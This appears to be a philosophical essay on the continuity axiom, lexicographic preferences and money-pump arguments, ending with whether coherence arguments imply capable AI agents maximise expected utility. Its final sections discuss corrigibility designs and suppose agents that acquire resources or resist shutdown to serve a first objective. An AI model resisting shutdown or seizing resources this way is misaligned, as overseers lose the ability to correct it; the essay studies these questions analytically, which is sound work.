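Larry Temkin argued in 2001 that four attractive claims can't all be true. His example is a series of yearly incomes that starts above $1 million and falls to zero one dollar at a time.

- Continuity for easy cases: if each of three outcomes is slightly worse than the one before, the middle outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between the other two, with both probabilities positive.
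- Transitivity.
- Substitution of equivalents: replacing a prize in a lottery with something equally good makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Independence implies this.
- Discontinuity for the extreme case: for someone with a very high income, no chance of an extra dollar is worth any risk of losing everything.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that Temkin's proof fails. He assumed that every outcome's value is a real number and that a lottery's value is its expected value. These assumptions already imply continuity everywhere, because any number between two others is a weighted average of them. For example, 7 is 5/8 of 10 plus 3/8 of 2.

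Their own proof avoids this assumption. Take five outcomes a, b, c, d and e, ordered from best to worst, and suppose for simplicity that a fifty-fifty chance of moving up or down one place is always as good as staying put. Then b is as good as a fifty-fifty lottery between a and c, c is as good as one between b and d, and d is as good as one between c and e.

1. In the lottery that ties with c, replace d with its equivalent. Now c ties with a lottery that gives b with probability 1/2, c with probability 1/4 and e with probability 1/4.
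2. In the lottery that ties with b, replace c with this new lottery. Now b ties with a lottery that gives a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/4, and c and e with probability 1/8 each.

With other odds the numbers change, but the chance of e stays positive. For a series of any length, the same method shows that the agent is indifferent between the second-best outcome and a lottery that risks the worst outcome and offers at most the best, which is only slightly better than the second-best.

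This isn't quite continuity for the extreme case, since the lottery also includes intermediate outcomes. Jensen's *Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom* (2012) contains the full result. As Stefánsson reports it, continuity between neighbouring outcomes, together with independence and transitivity, implies continuity for every triple of outcomes in the series.

In the example, we can cancel the intermediate outcomes. Replacing only c in the lottery that ties with b gives a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/4 and d with probability 1/4. Independence lets us remove the shared 1/4 chance of b from both sides, so b ties with a 2/3 chance of a and a 1/3 chance of d. Continuing in this way, we find that b ties with a 3/4 chance of a and a 1/4 chance of e.

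The risk that this argument yields can be extremely small. Suppose the incomes run from $1 million down to zero in one-dollar steps. If the agent is indifferent to an even chance of gaining or losing a dollar at every step, then a sure $999,999 is as good as a lottery with a one-in-a-million risk of zero and $1 million otherwise. But if the agent needs a 50.1% chance of gaining the dollar at every step, the risk of zero must be below one in 10¹⁷⁰⁰, far smaller than the risk in Resnik's reply. The chain argument therefore refutes only the claim that no risk is small enough, and an agent can satisfy continuity while refusing every risk of ruin that anyone could detect.

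### Doing without substitution

Anyone who still makes that claim has to reject one of the other premises. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider giving up transitivity a desperate measure. Substitution is easier to doubt, because of examples like Allais's. Someone who values safety might consider a sure $1,000 exactly as good as a 90% chance of $3,000. Now suppose she gets one or the other only if a coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise. Neither option is safe any more, so she might prefer the chance of $3,000.

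But the prizes in that example are far apart, while neighbouring incomes in Temkin's series are only a dollar apart. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove a version of the result that doesn't use substitution. They extend continuity for easy cases to lotteries, and assume that if one option is slightly worse than another, anything exactly as good as the first is also slightly worse than the second. Suppose c is exactly as good as a lottery L that carries a risk of disaster. Since c is slightly worse than b, so is L. By the extended principle, b is exactly as good as some lottery between a and L, and that lottery also carries a risk of disaster.

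Stefánsson, who rejects independence for other reasons, uses a premise about trade-offs instead. Under this premise, if the worse prize in a two-prize lottery becomes one step worse, some higher probability of the good prize, still below 1, makes up for it. For an agent who maximises expected money, a 1/2 chance of $4 with $2 otherwise is as good as a sure $3. When the $2 falls to $1, the chance of $4 must rise to 2/3, and when it falls to zero, to 3/4. Repeating the step brings the worse prize down to the catastrophe, and by transitivity of indifference the final lottery is as good as the first. With a matching premise about improving the good prize, Stefánsson derives continuity for every triple.

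These premises are plausible for an agent who wants as much as she can get, when there is no risk, of something that varies smoothly, such as income. But an agent whose first aim is to minimise the probability of the worst outcome rejects the trade-off premise at the final step, where the worse prize is the worst outcome. She then has to explain why that step differs from the others.

### Breaking the chain at a threshold

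Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the premise of continuity for easy cases. Somewhere in the series, satisfactory incomes give way to unsatisfactory ones. Suppose the lowest satisfactory income is $30,000. Someone guaranteed $30,000 might refuse any risk of $29,999 for a chance of $30,001, because she cares about having a satisfactory income. Peter Vallentyne objects that it is irrational to attach so much importance to a boundary between outcomes that hardly differ. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that people may reasonably care which category an outcome falls into, such as whether their life is at least satisfactory.

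If the boundary is vague, there is no particular step at which continuity definitely fails. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz compare this to the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time. The principle that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else seems true because no single application of it is definitely false, yet applied repeatedly it implies that a single grain is a heap. They think continuity for easy cases seems plausible for the same reason.

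This explains how the chain argument could mislead us, but thresholds also create problems. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson (2024) examines a rule that Bartha, DesRoches and Steel proposed for public policy: first minimise the probability of a catastrophe, then maximise ordinary expected utility. Suppose a government counts x patients in intensive care as catastrophic. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown there will be at most x − 1, and it decides that the economic gain from staying open is worth this. Then an unreliable expert predicts x. If the government gives this prediction any credence, then under the rule no economic gain can justify staying open, even though the two predictions differ by only one patient. According to Stefánsson, making the threshold vague avoids this but leads to either cyclical choices or situations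 in which no option is permissible.

The trilemma is less worrying when the catastrophe is all or nothing. Stefánsson grants, for the sake of argument, that human extinction may be like this, but notes that one could also see it as a matter of how many people ever live. Death raises the same question, because a series of lives, each a day shorter than the last, leads in small steps from a long life to death tomorrow.

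In the earlier paper, Stefánsson suggests a compromise for the moderate agent, who can accept a risk of catastrophe but only for a large enough gain. His example has ten outcomes, of which only the worst is catastrophic, and the gain must be at least seven steps. The third-worst outcome then ties with some lottery between the best outcome and the catastrophe, but the second-best outcome doesn't. Continuity holds without restriction among the other nine outcomes.

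This compromise is incompatible with substitution. By continuity among the nine, the second-best outcome ties with some lottery between the best and the third-worst. Substitution lets us replace the third-worst outcome in that lottery with its equivalent, a lottery between the best outcome and the catastrophe. The second-best outcome then ties with a lottery between those two, which the compromise excludes. Stefánsson can accept this because he rejects independence. But an agent who satisfies independence, and has continuous preferences over gambles for money alone, can't be willing to risk death for a million dollars and unwilling to risk it for any one of the dollars that make up the million.

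### When the first criterion takes over

The survival-first agent avoids the chain argument. If slight losses affect only money, no series of them leads to death. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that this kind of absolute priority becomes implausible once we compare lotteries. In any outcome the agent either lives or dies, but a lottery's probability of survival can take any value from 0 to 1. For this agent, even the smallest difference in that probability outweighs any difference in money.

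The most serious objection to lexicographic preferences over lotteries is that two real options almost never give exactly the same probability of survival. Taking a different route to work changes it slightly, and so does eating a different lunch. The agent was supposed to care about money whenever her life wasn't at stake, but her life is nearly always slightly at stake, so money almost never affects her choices. The objection applies to public decisions as well. Stefánsson points out that Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, violates continuity. A government that applied the rule literally would have to choose between two school curricula by their effect on the risk of human extinction.

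*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) extends the objection to every theory on which one kind of reason outweighs any amount of another. Suppose a donor thinks an artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief. Almost anyone might produce a masterpiece with enough training and money, so if any chance of one takes priority, all charitable donations should go to art. If only certainty takes priority, the donor can ignore art, because no donation is certain to produce a masterpiece.

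The Center for Reducing Suffering rejects a similar objection, that prioritizing the reduction of extreme suffering over that of mild suffering would require us to devote all our resources to a narrow range of actions. It may be right, since many kinds of activity could affect the amount of extreme suffering. But we would still choose among them by their effects on extreme suffering, and mild suffering would matter only when those effects were exactly equal.

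### Thresholds and imprecise probabilities

Ignoring small probabilities can restore a role for the second criterion. Suppose Huemer's donor gives art priority only when the chance of a masterpiece is above 10%. Two struggling artists each need $10,000, and each has an independent 9% chance of producing a masterpiece with this support. If we consider each gift separately, the money should go to the poor. But supporting both artists gives about a 17% chance of at least one masterpiece, so the two gifts together are the right choice. Whether the donor should support the artists therefore depends on whether we count the gifts as one action or two.

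Another way is to ignore small differences in probability. Suppose an agent ranks these options by survival, but treats differences of less than half a percentage point as ties and settles them by expected money:

| Option | Probability of survival | Range, if the probability is imprecise | Expected money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.0% | 98.7–99.3% | $0 |
| B | 98.6% | 98.3–98.9% | $10 |
| C | 98.2% | 97.9–98.5% | $20 |

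She prefers B to A and C to B for the money, but A to C for the safety. Her preferences form a cycle, so they are no longer an ordering and no utility function can represent them.

Rounding survival to the nearest whole percent avoids the cycle, because rounded numbers can be ranked consistently. The second criterion then matters whenever two options round to the same number. With at most 101 levels of survival, the ordering has a real-valued utility function. But Stefánsson's objection to sharp thresholds applies again, because a rise in survival from 98.49% to 98.51% outweighs any amount of money. The ranking also violates independence. Certain survival with no money ranks below a 99.6% chance of survival with expected money of $10, because both round to 100%. Mixing each option with a 1.4% chance of death lowers the survival probabilities to 98.6% and about 98.2%, which round to 99% and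 98%, so the preference reverses.

Imprecise probabilities don't solve the problem either. If the agent knows only the ranges in the table and treats options with overlapping ranges as tied, the same cycle returns, because A's range overlaps B's and B's overlaps C's, but A's lies entirely above C's. She could instead treat options with overlapping ranges as incomparable, but then expected money wouldn't rank them, and her preferences would be incomplete.

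Bartha and DesRoches, as Stefánsson quotes them, argue instead that when probabilities and utilities are too indeterminate for standard decision theory, the need to act can justify using a lexicographic model. This is a practical reason for putting catastrophe first, and it doesn't give the second criterion a larger role.

Continuity alone doesn't prevent the first criterion from deciding almost every choice. An expected-utility maximiser for whom death is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as bad as losing a dollar satisfies the Archimedean axiom, but she would still choose her lunch by its effect on her probability of survival. The objection is therefore to giving one criterion too much weight, whether finite or infinite. To protect the second criterion, we would need an upper limit on the first's weight, but the Archimedean axiom requires only that this weight be finite.

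### Norm or convenience

A theorist can assume continuity because she thinks rational preferences must be continuous, or because it makes preferences easier to represent. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* starts from the first view. It points out that to argue from the axioms that people should maximise expected utility, we would have to explain why rational preferences must satisfy each axiom, including continuity.

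Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt that rationality requires continuous preferences, since they see nothing irrational in refusing to risk a disaster for a small gain. Stefánsson finds it too extreme to refuse every risk of catastrophe whatever the possible gain, and very hard to believe that the correct ranking of risky prospects gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority. But he also shows that an agent can consistently reject full continuity if she accepts weaker versions of it and gives up independence.

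Schmeidler's remark that economists assume topological conditions for mathematical convenience belongs to the second view, as does Chipman's complaint that the countability condition behind real-valued utility has no intuitive economic appeal. Convenience is a good enough reason to assume continuity when describing behaviour, because any finite set of choices that fits a preference ordering also fits a continuous one. Convenience can also favour models without continuity. Bartha and DesRoches cite ease of computation as an advantage of their lexicographic model, because comparing two probabilities of catastrophe can be easier than estimating every utility.

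But convenience gives the survival-first agent no reason to change her preferences. Real numbers can't represent them, but that is a problem for the person trying to represent them. To show that she is irrational, one would have to identify something that goes wrong for her by her own standards. The textbook suggests looking for patently bad choices in multi-stage decisions, and illustrates the idea with an agent whose cyclic preferences lead her to pay for one trade after another. The survival-first agent's preferences aren't cyclic, so an argument against her would have to rest on a different kind of loss.

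## What coherence arguments establish about AI agents

AI safety researchers have claimed to find such a loss. According to a coherence argument, an agent that is not an expected-utility maximiser will pursue strategies that are worse by its own lights. The argument usually goes as follows:

1. Unless an agent behaves as an expected-utility maximiser, it will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy. This means that another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
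2. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable AI agents will behave as expected-utility maximisers.

People who use the argument often add that such agents would try to acquire resources and resist shutdown. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley traces the argument to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. Omohundro set out to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities, which are ways for an agent to lose resources without benefit.

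The standard reference is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which relies largely on money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. She then accepts a free swap to onion and another to mushroom, so she has lost a penny and gets the same slice she would have had without trading.

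A second money pump works against agents who violate independence. Suppose someone prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin flip will decide whether she plays, and a switch, initially set to the sure $1 million, determines which option she plays for. Before the flip, her options are a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch. If she wins the flip, she prefers the sure $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back.

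Yudkowsky also uses bets to argue that degrees of belief must behave like probabilities. Someone who thinks a coin is 60% likely to land heads and 70% likely to land tails would trade an apple for a bet that gives her 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because she values that bet at 1.04 apples. In a footnote, he calls these examples intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs. For the general result, he refers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

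### Which axiom each pump supports

The pizza pump doesn't work on an agent who knows all the offers in advance and plans ahead. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) repairs it by having the exploiter ask for payment first. Suppose the agent holds an onion slice. An exploiter offers to leave her alone for a penny. If she refuses, he will offer her a pineapple slice for her onion slice, and if she refuses that too, he will offer a mushroom slice.

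She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take mushroom over onion. The second offer is therefore a choice between pineapple and mushroom, and she would take pineapple. That makes the first offer a choice between onion minus a penny and pineapple, so she pays the penny. She could have kept the onion slice for free by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson gives a similar argument for independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a lottery between B and C to the corresponding lottery between A and C. She holds the lottery between B and C, and if B comes up, the exploiter will offer her A in exchange. She knows she would accept, so in effect she holds the lottery between A and C, which she likes less. She therefore accepts an offer to rule out the swap for a payment, although she could have refused both offers and kept her original lottery for free.

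| Axiom | Yudkowsky | Gustafsson |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No pump | Paying to keep an option that she can't compare with another |
| Transitivity | The pizza cycle | Paying in advance to avoid the cycle |
| Independence | The switch and the coin | Paying in advance to prevent a later swap |
| Archimedean axiom | No pump | Paying a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in probability |

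These pumps also rely on a continuity assumption. If the agent prefers one thing to another, she must still prefer it after making some small enough payment. Without this assumption, an agent with cyclic preferences could avoid exploitation by never paying for anything. But the assumption is much weaker than the Archimedean axiom, and the survival-first agent can satisfy it.

### Why a lexicographic agent escapes

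An agent may have a finite list of utility functions and compare lotteries lexicographically by their expected utilities. By Hausner's theorem, such an agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but may violate the Archimedean axiom.

A list of numbers counts as positive if its first non-zero entry is positive. The agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when subtracting M's list of expected utilities from L's gives a positive list. The sum of two positive lists is positive, and so is any positive multiple of a positive list.

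Now suppose an exploiter designs a finite series of offers and chance events, and the agent knows all the offers and probabilities. A plan says which offers she will accept in every situation that could arise, so each plan gives her a lottery. She works out her plan backwards from the end. We can prove that no other available plan gives her a better lottery:

1. After the last offer and the last chance event, nothing remains to choose, so the claim holds there.
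2. Suppose she faces an offer, and the claim holds for everything that could follow. She picks the branch whose continuation she ranks highest. By transitivity, this is at least as good as any plan that starts with either branch.
3. Suppose a chance event comes next, and the claim holds after each of its results. For each result, her list of expected utilities minus that of any other plan is positive or all zeros. Multiplying these differences by the probabilities of the results and adding them up again gives a list that is positive or all zeros. So her plan is at least as good as the other one before the event too.
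4. Working back to the start, her plan is at least as good as every other, including the plan of refusing every offer.
5. Suppose her plan were a sure loss. Then some other plan would give a result at least as good in every possible case, and better in at least one case with positive probability. Adding up the differences as in step 3 would make that plan strictly better, which contradicts step 4.

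The proof never uses continuity. It assumes that the exploiter knows no more than the agent and that the agent's preferences stay fixed, but an expected-utility maximiser also needs these conditions to avoid exploitation.

Infinite series of offers cause trouble for both kinds of agent. Gustafsson describes a series in which each trade adds some money, but anyone who accepts them all has to give everything back and pay a fee. An expected-utility maximiser that considered one trade at a time would accept them all.

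With lotteries over finitely many outcomes, a lexicographic agent can't be trapped by an endless series of improvements whose limit is worse than the starting point. Along such a series, the first expected utility never falls. If it keeps rising, it is higher at the limit than at any term, so the agent prefers the limit. If it stops rising, the same reasoning applies to the second expected utility, and so on. Limit reversals in a lexicographic ordering come from sequences that get worse, and the agent would not accept those trades.

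### An attempted pump

Suppose the survival-first agent has a 1% risk of death and will have $100 if she survives. An exploiter offers to cut the risk to 0.9% for $50, and she accepts. He then offers to cut it to 0.89% for another $49, and she accepts again. She now has $1 and a 0.89% risk of death.

To complete the pump, the exploiter must bring her back to a 1% risk with less than $100. But she refuses any trade that raises her risk, even for a million dollars. If a trade leaves her risk unchanged, she accepts it only if it increases her expected money. She has spent $99, but each payment bought some safety, which she values more than any amount of money.

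Even if the money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence all succeed, they show only that a capable agent maximises a vector of expected utilities, compared lexicographically, and not that a single expected utility can represent its preferences.

Yudkowsky also argues that an agent who never wastes fruit must trade at consistent prices. In his example, Alice gives up 8 apples for 2 oranges. She then trades one orange for 2 apples and the other for 3, which leaves her 3 apples short. The claim is correct for a finite list of trades that can be scaled up or down. Either some positive prices make every trade acceptable, or some combination of the trades loses fruit and gains none.

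But the claim fails for the full set of trades an agent would accept. Suppose Alice wants as many apples as possible and uses oranges only to break ties. Every trade she accepts either gains apples or leaves them unchanged without costing any oranges, so no combination of trades can waste fruit. Yet no single price fits all the trades she would accept. If an apple were worth a million oranges to her, for example, she would refuse to give up an orange for a two-millionth of an apple, but she would accept that trade.

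### Gustafsson's argument for continuity

Gustafsson offers an argument for the Archimedean axiom that he calls only "almost" a money-pump argument. An agent can violate the axiom in two ways, and he has a scheme for each. The "Lexi-Pessimist Pump" applies to agents like the survival-first agent. Suppose she holds a lottery that gives her $100 with probability q and kills her otherwise. She will exchange it for a sure $50 for any q below 1, however close to 1. She then gives up $50 for a trade that is almost certain to make no other difference. The "Lexi-Optimist Pump" applies to agents who would pay a fixed price for any chance, however small, of some prize, such as someone who would pay $50 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of eternal life and the same for any smaller chance.

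To conclude that these agents are irrational, Gustafsson needs his Principle of Limit Unexploitability. Roughly, it forbids paying an exploiter a fixed amount when the agent is arbitrarily likely to end up with what it already had, minus the payment. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps, which forbids paying for something one could have kept for free.

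The weaker principle isn't enough here, because the survival-first agent never pays for nothing. Whenever q is below 1, her payment removes a risk of death. If q were exactly 1, it would buy nothing, and she would refuse to pay.

The stronger principle assumes most of what the argument is meant to prove. The agent prefers a sure $100 to a sure $50, and a sure $50 to every lottery between $100 and death that carries some risk of death. These preferences violate the Archimedean axiom. The principle therefore rules out certain violations of the axiom directly, and someone who considers those violations rational has no reason to accept the principle.

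Gustafsson also argues that an agent who considers one outcome infinitely better than another should accept any finite loss for the smallest increase in its probability, which seems fanatical. This is a version of the objection that the first criterion ends up deciding nearly every choice. It gives us reason to doubt the survival-first agent's priorities, but it doesn't show that she loses anything by her own standards.

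### Said Achmiz's objection

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has four axioms, but Yudkowsky's post defends only transitivity and independence. Said Achmiz pointed this out in a comment under the post. He considered the other two axioms, completeness and continuity, the most doubtful, quoted the economist Robert Aumann's remark that completeness is perhaps the most questionable axiom, and asked what bad consequences follow from violating either.

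A later reviewer on the same page dismissed the comment and said that most critics know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and overlook others, such as the complete class theorem. According to Yudkowsky's summary of the latter, any decision rule either corresponds to Bayesian updating from some prior probabilities or is dominated by a rule that does.

The complete class theorem can't show that an agent must have a real-valued utility for each outcome, because it assumes one. It also allows lexicographic choice between states of the world. For example, suppose there are two states, and an agent can choose any utility y from 0 to 2 in the second. The highest utility it can then get in the first is 1 if y is at most 1, and 1 − (y − 1)² if y is higher.

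The option with utility 1 in both states is not dominated, since more utility in the second state would mean less in the first. But an agent who gives the second state any positive probability won't choose it. Raising y from 1 to 1 + d gains d in the second state and loses only d² in the first, so it raises expected utility when d is small enough.

An option with utility 1 in both of two states dominates an option with utility 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, but an agent who gives the second state probability zero is indifferent between them. An agent who compares options by the first state, and uses the second only to break ties, always chooses the option with utility 1 in both. She never picks a dominated option, but no assignment of probabilities explains why she breaks the tie this way.

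### Must a computable agent have continuous preferences?

Another commenter replied to Achmiz that continuity is a reasonable assumption because all computable functions are continuous, and any agent we build will be computable. The commenter later noted that the continuity axiom differs from assuming a continuous utility function, but still thought computability probably justified the axiom.

The mathematical claim concerns exact real numbers, which a program can receive only as an endless series of digits or approximations. The program must produce each part of its output after reading finitely many of them. Suppose a function is 1 when its input is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. However many zeros the program has read after the decimal point in 1.0000, a non-zero digit could still follow, so it can never safely output 1. A function with a jump is therefore not computable on exact real numbers.

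The same problem affects the survival-first agent. She has to know whether two probabilities of survival are exactly equal before she considers money. If they are equal and she receives them digit by digit, she will never find out.

An expected-utility maximiser can't always detect a tie between exact real numbers either. But she can estimate both expected utilities to within a small margin and choose the option with the higher estimate, losing very little if she is wrong. The survival-first agent can't do this, because even a tiny error about survival could make her ignore a large difference in money. So the reply does identify a practical disadvantage of lexicographic preferences.

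A computable agent need not satisfy the Archimedean axiom. Suppose all probabilities are rational numbers and all prizes other than death are whole numbers of dollars. A computer can then store each lottery exactly and check whether two probabilities are equal, so it can compute the survival-first ranking, which compares money only when the chances of death are equal. This ranking violates the axiom because a sure $0 beats every lottery between $1 and death that has a positive chance of death, however small. Since there are only countably many lotteries with these probabilities and prizes, the ranking has a utility function, but it has no expected-utility representation.

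A real machine has finitely many states, so it can distinguish only finitely many options. If its preferences over them are complete and transitive, we can find a utility function by counting, without assuming continuity. Representing the preferences by expected utility requires more, but a large enough finite weight on survival can achieve this, as it did for finite data. If a machine stores probabilities as multiples of 2⁻⁵³ and expected money never exceeds $1 million, any weight above about 9 × 10²¹ dollars is large enough. We can call such a machine an expected-utility maximiser whether or not it would ever trade safety for money.

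Achmiz instead argued that even if discontinuous preferences led to an uncomputable utility function, this would be no reason for an agent to change its preferences, since we could equally conclude that the agent shouldn't use a utility function. Achmiz also claimed that preferences violating continuity have no utility function at all. This is true for an agent who satisfies independence over all lotteries with real-valued probabilities, but not in general, as the earlier agent with the 99% survival threshold shows.

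### Thornley's critique of completeness

Thornley raises a different objection to the first premise of the coherence argument. None of the theorems usually cited for it states that agents who don't maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which preferences have an expected-utility representation, and isn't about dominated strategies. Arguments from bets constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

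Thornley then argues that capable agents need not have complete preferences. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. Since it doesn't, her preferences are incomplete.

Such an agent could swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. But her preferences don't require her to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that the agent avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one she previously turned down. If she knows the offers in advance, plans ahead and has transitive strict preferences, she can follow this policy without acting against any preference.

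Yudkowsky replied that if an agent can't compare two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump, and the agent won't object. But an agent with Thornley's policy would refuse the swap that completes the pump. A commenter on Thornley's post defended completeness as reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the theorems assume completeness, but considered it a minor omission to leave that assumption out when describing them in ordinary language.

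Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump. Suppose the agent has the egg, and the exploiter makes up to four offers, each only if she refuses the one before:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album minus $1.

At the last offer, she might choose either the egg or the album minus $1. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with something worse than the album, but never with anything better, so she would accept it as a precaution. This means that at the second offer, she might choose either the egg minus $2 or the album. If she accepts the first offer, she gets the egg minus $1. Refusing it could leave her with the egg minus $2, and never with anything better than the egg minus $1, so she accepts and pays $1 for an egg she could have kept for free.

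Thornley's policy blocks this money pump, because an agent who turned down the album would never accept the album minus $1. Gustafsson objects that once the album is no longer available, having turned it down gives her no reason to refuse the album minus $1. That may be right about rationality, but the coherence argument is a prediction about what capable AI agents will do, and an agent can follow the policy and avoid these losses without acting against its preferences. Thornley's reply is therefore stronger against the prediction than against Gustafsson's own conclusion.

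Coherence arguments leave continuity unestablished, whichever side is right about completeness. The survival-first agent has complete preferences and needs no special policy to avoid exploitation. So even if every capable agent must have complete preferences, it could still rank its objectives lexicographically. By Schmeidler's theorem, sufficiently strong continuity conditions imply completeness, but the theorem can't support a coherence argument for completeness unless continuity has already been established.

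### Ranked objectives in AI design

Some AI researchers deliberately give one objective priority over others. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents methods for training an agent with several reward signals. The rewards are in a true lexicographic order, so the agent should maximise the first, then maximise the second among the policies that do best on the first, and so on.

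*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design for agents meant to let people correct them or switch them off. The design has five utility functions, which cover deference to humans, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Nayebi describes the combination as lexicographic but implements it with finite weights separated by large gaps, so a single real-valued utility function can represent it.

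Giving the higher-priority objective a finite weight is equivalent to giving it absolute priority only when changes in that objective can't be arbitrarily small. Otherwise the agent could accept a small enough fall in the probability that it obeys a shutdown command in exchange for a large enough gain in a lower-priority objective.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one numerical reward only if the underlying preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including continuity, and a further condition on how they treat time. Giving safety absolute priority over all possible lotteries violates continuity, so a designer who wants this must train with more than one reward.

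In practice, an agent with a true lexicographic order can rarely use its second objective, because learned estimates of the first almost never tie exactly. One remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the agent exploitable. In the earlier example, an agent who ignored differences in survival of less than half a percentage point preferred C to B and B to A for the money, but A to C for the safety.

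Suppose this agent holds C, and an exploiter asks for a penny to go away. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will offer B in exchange for C, and if the agent refuses that, he will offer A instead. The agent would accept the last offer because it prefers A to C. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to A, and the agent prefers B to A, so it would accept B. This means that refusing to pay the penny would leave it with B, and it prefers C minus a penny to B. It therefore pays to keep C, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

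Rounding survival to the nearest percent avoids the cycle but violates independence, so the agent is vulnerable to the money pump for independence instead. In the earlier example, the agent preferred a 99.6% chance of survival with expected money of $10 to certain survival with no money, but the preference reversed when a 1.4% risk of death came first. Before facing that risk, the agent would pay a penny to rule out a later exchange it knows it would accept, although it could have kept the penny by refusing both the payment and the exchange. Exact priority and finite weights both avoid this loss.

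Because coherence arguments don't establish continuity, we can't reject a design with absolute priorities on the ground that a capable agent would exploit it. But absolute priorities don't make an agent safe. An agent whose first objective is to complete some task would spend any amount of money to make success slightly more likely, and would resist shutdown if that helped. It would stop considering its second objective if doing so used any resources that could serve the first. An agent whose first objective is to obey shutdown commands has different incentives, but these come from the content of that objective, not from the lexicographic order.
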